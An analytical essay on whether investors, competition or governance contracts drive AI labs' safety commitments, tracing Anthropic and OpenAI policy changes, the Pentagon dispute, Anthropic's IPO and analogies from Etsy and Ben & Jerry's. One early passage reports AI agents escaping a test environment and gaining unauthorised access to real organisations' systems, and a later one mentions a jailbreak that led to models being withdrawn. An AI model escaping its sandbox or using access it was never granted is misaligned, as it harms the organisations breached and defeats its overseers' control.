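Some of these dates look suspicious. OpenAI loosened its framework 15 days after SoftBank promised it up to $40 billion, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause 12 days after announcing a $30 billion round. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* follows that commitment over a longer period. It was in place when Anthropic was worth $4 billion, remained at $183 billion, and was gone at $380 billion. The blogger adds that this does not prove that the valuation caused the change.

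Other rows suggest the opposite. Anthropic published its first policy six days before Amazon announced its investment, when the two companies must already have been well into negotiations. Amazon could have objected to a promise that might cost it money, but it invested anyway. This fits the idea that a company attracts investors who accept its policies, though Amazon may have thought that Anthropic would never pause.

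The promise about evaluators is the hardest to explain by investor pressure. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its most capable systems, and promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Altman made the same promise about access for OpenAI. Anthropic's promise could have been meant to reassure nervous investors, since the company filed its prospectus only weeks later, on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026), but OpenAI was not about to list. Both companies had also had safety scares that summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into parts of another company's systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, and Anthropic had searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

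Anthropic's promise also had limits. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let the evaluators in but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

### Why the dates cannot show the cause

AI companies raise money so often that almost any policy change will fall near a deal. Suppose a company announces four large deals a year on random dates, and count a revision as "near" a deal if it comes within 30 days on either side. Each deal then covers 61 days of the year. The chance that a revision on a random day is near at least one deal is:

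1 − (304/365)⁴ ≈ 52%

Four of the six framework versions in the table appeared within 30 days of a dated deal. Chance alone would produce about three, and with so few cases, a difference of one isn't meaningful.

The deals are also partly secret. Anthropic blacked out Google's revenue targets in the contracts it published, and OpenAI has published much less. A side letter on safety could exist at either company without appearing in the table, though it is equally possible that no investor has ever asked for one.

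The worst problem is that several things change at once. Between 12 and 24 February 2026, Anthropic closed its funding round, replaced its safety policy and received an ultimatum from the Pentagon. Amodei met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on the day the new policy took effect. Rivals were also releasing strong models every few weeks. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *TIME* that stopping would not have helped anyone if competitors had kept going. He may have been sincere, but the round's investors, the government and the competition all pushed in the same direction, so the timing of the policy change does not show which of them, if any, caused it.

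Releasing a new model also creates a deadline for meeting safety commitments. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protecting models against certain sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. No large stake changed hands that month, so the launch is a much more likely cause of the change than any shareholder.

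Three companies with different owners changed their safety commitments in much the same direction, which suggests that competition influenced them more than any particular investor did. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, rewrote its framework in 2025 to allow for what rivals did. Anthropic, whose founders did not yet control the general vote, made a similar change ten months later. Google, an ordinary listed company, cited global competition when it dropped its ban on weapons work.

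### Two partners who affected a release

In late 2022, before OpenAI had released GPT-4, Microsoft tested the model on Bing users in India. Microsoft did this before getting approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies had set up to approve such releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to *The New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had.

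OpenAI's directors learned of the missed approval from an employee, not from Altman. According to Keach Hagey, a journalist who wrote a book about Altman, the employee asked one of the independent directors about it in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it.

Microsoft's release of GPT-4 is the closest thing to direct evidence that an investor weakened a safety check at one of these companies. Microsoft could release the model to users by itself because it had a licence to it and ran the computers. It had no vote on OpenAI's board and did not ask OpenAI to change a policy. A licensee could have done the same without any financial stake, but a venture fund with Microsoft's stake and no licence could not. The episode therefore supports the view that contracts matter more than shares.

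The buyer's identity may also have played a part. Microsoft wanted to catch up with Google in search, and a licensee without a rival to catch might have waited for the board, though there is no second licensee to compare it with. Microsoft is also not known to have faced any consequences for the breach, so the joint board was a weak restraint on whoever held the licence.

Another large investor's actions led to more caution about a release in June 2026, when Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because of US export controls. The trigger was a jailbreak, and Amazon, the investor, told the government about it, according to Mike Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt.

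Amazon had no vote to stop the release, but it did not need one, because anyone who found the jailbreak could have reported it. Its identity probably mattered somewhat, since a government is more likely to act on a warning from Amazon than on one from an unknown researcher. But the relevant parts of that identity were its size and technical skill. Its motives are hard to determine, because it profits from Claude, owns part of OpenAI and builds its own models.

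### Gulf money and Amodei's 2025 memo

Anthropic's attitude to Gulf investors changed within about sixteen months. In March 2024, it reportedly refused to let Saudi investors buy FTX's stake in Anthropic, while a fund owned by Abu Dhabi became the largest buyer. In July 2025, *WIRED* published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic itself would seek money from the Gulf. Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and MGX co-led the next one.

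Amodei wrote that taking the investors' money would probably enrich dictators and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought that more than $100 billion might be available in the region and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

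His safeguard was for Anthropic to take purely financial investments that gave the funds no say over the company. He still opposed building large AI training centres in the Gulf, because authoritarian governments could seize or exploit them. His position is almost exactly the view that an investor's contracts and votes matter, rather than its identity.

But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also warned that the implicit promise of money in later rounds could give the investors some "soft power" even without votes, making their requests harder to refuse. He suspected that the largest sums might not be available unless Anthropic agreed to some of those requests. His answer was to find out how much the company could raise without agreeing to them, then hold firm.

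The memo also complicates the idea that companies select agreeable investors. Anthropic loosened its standard for an acceptable investor as the cost of computing rose, though nothing suggests that Gulf governments had become more democratic. A company is therefore least likely to be selective when it is short of money, which is also when an investor can ask for the most.

No public evidence connects the Gulf funds to the end of Anthropic's promise to pause, and they had no obvious reason to want the promise dropped beyond every shareholder's interest in faster growth. Amodei's own list of worries suggests a better test, which is whether Anthropic gives up its opposition to large training centres in the Gulf while raising money there. These investors in particular would have reason to seek that change.

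### Investors in the Pentagon dispute

The best-documented disagreement between Anthropic's managers and some of its investors began in the same month as the new safety policy. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February 2026, Amodei said that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand (Toropin and O'Brien, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*, 2026). President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, later confirmed that they had been arguing over limits on Claude's use, not access to it, according to Constantin's *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real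 fight* (2026).

Several investors wanted a settlement. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) described them as racing to contain the damage. Lightspeed and Iconiq, investment firms that had led recent funding rounds, contacted other shareholders to look for a solution, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the roughly 270 investors were unhappy with Amodei's hard line, but they disagreed about how much harm the dispute would do.

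The largest investors were publicly quiet. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic came up when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth. Fortune, relaying Semafor's reporting, said Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side. But a trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote a letter expressing concern about the Pentagon's label, which let its members object without acting alone.

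Anthropic kept both of its limits. On 5 March, Amodei apologised for the tone of a leaked internal message about the dispute and said the company would go to court. If investors had any effect, it may have been on the tone. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against the company. In September a divided appeals court upheld the supply chain risk label, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reported in October that the company wanted all the court's judges to reconsider the 2–1 ruling.

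This outcome fits the view that formal rights decide such disputes. The investors who wanted a compromise could not outvote Amodei, and Amazon could not vote at all. The outcome fits badly with a strong version of the idea that a buyer's identity matters. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and MGX have all invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, yet OpenAI agreed to terms similar to those that Anthropic refused. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, $50 billion of it from Amazon, on 27 February, the day that Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude. Because the two companies share these investors, the difference between their decisions must have come mainly from something else, most likely who was in charge.

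The test was fairly easy for Anthropic, though. The Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, and Anthropic's annualized revenue had been $9 billion two months earlier. The company had closed its $30 billion round on 12 February, so it needed nothing from its investors that month. If the dispute had started in January, with the round still open, the same calls from Lightspeed and Iconiq might have been harder to ignore.

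The investors also faced an unusual obstacle in Anthropic's staff, many of whom had joined partly because of the company's principles and would have been angry if it had given in to the government. A dispute over whether to test a model for another three months would attract less attention, and staff would be less likely to unite behind the delay.

### Early investors who worried about safety

Anthropic's first backers would be the best place to look for evidence that an investor's beliefs can shape a company directly. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million Series A in 2021. He had also helped to found two organisations that work on threats to human survival. Dustin Moskovitz invested in the same round.

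The documents for that round contained the early version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An ordinary venture fund might have refused to let a committee with no money at stake choose directors. Tallinn and the other investors accepted the arrangement, and may have welcomed it. But the founders had left OpenAI over their own safety concerns, and they picked investors who shared those concerns. There is no sign that Tallinn had to persuade the founders.

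In March 2023, Tallinn publicly disagreed with Anthropic by signing an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anthropic did not stop, even though Tallinn had led its first funding round and shared its stated concerns.

Tallinn's class of shares did carry one unusual right. Under Anthropic's earlier charter, Series A holders could block one of the two ways of overruling the trust. A holder who cared about the trust would have used this right to defend it, while one who cared only about the share price might have used it to help dismantle the trust. A sale of Series A stock from one kind of holder to the other could therefore have changed the result, even if the charter stayed the same.

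The share structure Anthropic adopted for its listing does not include that right. Early investors who still hold Class A shares now have the same vote per share as anyone who buys on Nasdaq, so their beliefs matter much less than they could have in 2024.

### What Anthropic tells investors about costly safety decisions

A listed company cannot screen everyone who wants to buy its stock, but it can disclose its policies in advance so that people who dislike them stay away. Anthropic does some of this in its prospectus. It states its public benefit duties on the cover page and warns elsewhere that it may delay or withhold a model on safety grounds.

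Investors had recently seen Anthropic restrict a product it could have sold widely, while a huge amount of money depended on the company's growth. In April 2026, seven months before the sale, Anthropic initially offered its Mythos model only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software. Fortune's *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) linked that decision to the listing.

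The prospectus also contains the opposite warning. Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). An investor could read these passages together as notice that safety may reduce profits and that pursuing profits may reduce safety, but neither passage indicates which will take priority in a particular case.

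The risk warnings in Anthropic's S-1 fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic told investors that its conflict with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled and could lead customers to delay purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Because of this disclosure, shareholders who later objected to the consequences of refusing the Pentagon would have trouble claiming that they hadn't been warned.

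Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company. He also found that its main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. Investors who bought on that basis may not have accepted the idea of a long pause.

The strong demand for the shares is ambiguous for the same reason. Anthropic sold them above the expected price range, and they rose on the first day. Buyers may have accepted that safety could cost them money or assumed that it never would. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Until then, investors who support the policy will behave the same way as those who do not believe it.

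Investors who want Anthropic to be more careful have few ways to insist on it. Sharma found that the published trust agreement lets outside shareholders sue to enforce the trust only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power, have held it for at least a year, and keep it throughout the case. The 10% threshold excludes the founders' Class F share. If it covers only the Class A shares, and there are about 12 billion of them, a group would need 1.2 billion shares, worth roughly $100 billion at the listing price. All the buyers in the public offering would together own about 9.4%, so they could not sue.

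A single buyer of a tenth of the company from Amazon would pass the threshold after a year. Whether that buyer supported the trust's role could then have legal consequences. Few other parts of Anthropic's structure give a new shareholder's beliefs that kind of effect, and hardly anyone could afford a stake that large.

### Etsy and Ben & Jerry's

Other companies with social commitments have been through changes of ownership that AI companies have not. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, listed its shares in 2015. It was a certified "B Corp", a status the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Etsy's growth slowed, its costs rose and its share price fell.

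In 2017, the hedge fund black-and-white Capital disclosed that it owned about 2% of Etsy and demanded changes. Two other investment firms, TPG and Dragoneer, were also buying shares. In May the board replaced the chief executive, and within two months Etsy announced it would cut about a fifth of its staff. The new chief executive closed the team responsible for Etsy's social mission. At the end of the year Etsy let its B Corp certification lapse, because keeping it would have required the company to legally become a benefit corporation.

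An investor with 2% could do this because Etsy's shares had ordinary votes and other shareholders were unhappy too. The same fund could not threaten Anthropic's founders with losing a vote. The fund's influence is hard to measure because Etsy's results were poor and its board might have acted anyway. Not every commitment disappeared. In 2019 Etsy began paying to offset the carbon emissions from all its deliveries, which cost little per parcel and appealed to customers.

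Ben & Jerry's is a closer match for Anthropic's trust. When Unilever bought the company in 2000 for $326 million, the merger agreement created an independent board to protect its social mission. Unilever controlled the finances and operations. The independent directors could sue, and they mostly chose their own successors, as the trustees do.

The arrangement lasted about two decades without a public break. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's independent board decided to stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded the next year by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which continued sales there. Ben & Jerry's sued, and the two companies settled. In 2024, Ben & Jerry's sued again, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza.

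Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became the parent of Ben & Jerry's. Magnum then imposed a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which forced out the chair of the independent board, Anuradha Mittal. The owner's tolerance for the board had declined under the same agreement.

The contract mattered because without it, Unilever could have ignored the board from the first day, as Google could with DeepMind's ethics board once nobody outside the company could enforce the terms. But the contract only gave the independent directors grounds to argue in court. It held easily while the mission did little harm to Unilever's business, and both sides fought over it when the harm grew. The equivalent at an AI company would be a trust that everyone respected until it tried to delay the most valuable model.

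### Studies of owners in other industries

Two companies are too few to show how owners behave in general. The best studies compare many companies and try to separate an owner's influence from the owner's choice of which companies to buy.

Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and Gupta (2024) studied American nursing homes bought by private-equity firms in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*. These firms usually borrow to buy a company outright, aim to raise its profits and sell it within several years. The homes tended to attract healthier patients after the purchase, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. To correct for this, the researchers used the fact that patients usually go to a home near where they live. Whether a patient enters a private-equity home therefore depends partly on distance, which has little to do with the patient's health.

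With that correction, private-equity ownership raised the death rate of short-stay Medicare patients by about 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell. The type of owner therefore affected safety, but this effect would not have been visible in the uncorrected figures.

In *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, Heath, Macciocchi, Michaely and Ringgenberg (2023) studied funds that promise to invest responsibly. The companies in these funds' portfolios polluted less and had safer workplaces than others. But when an outside event changed how much money the funds had to invest, the researchers found no significant change in the companies' behaviour. The funds had picked companies that already behaved well, and had rarely used shareholder proposals to push for improvements.

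The two results differ because the owners had different powers. The private-equity firms controlled the nursing homes and could cut the number of nurses, whereas the responsible funds held small stakes in large companies. A sovereign fund with 3% of Anthropic is in much the same position as those funds, whatever it believes about safety. A company that bought a small AI laboratory outright would be like the private-equity firms, and its attitude to testing would matter from the day it took over.
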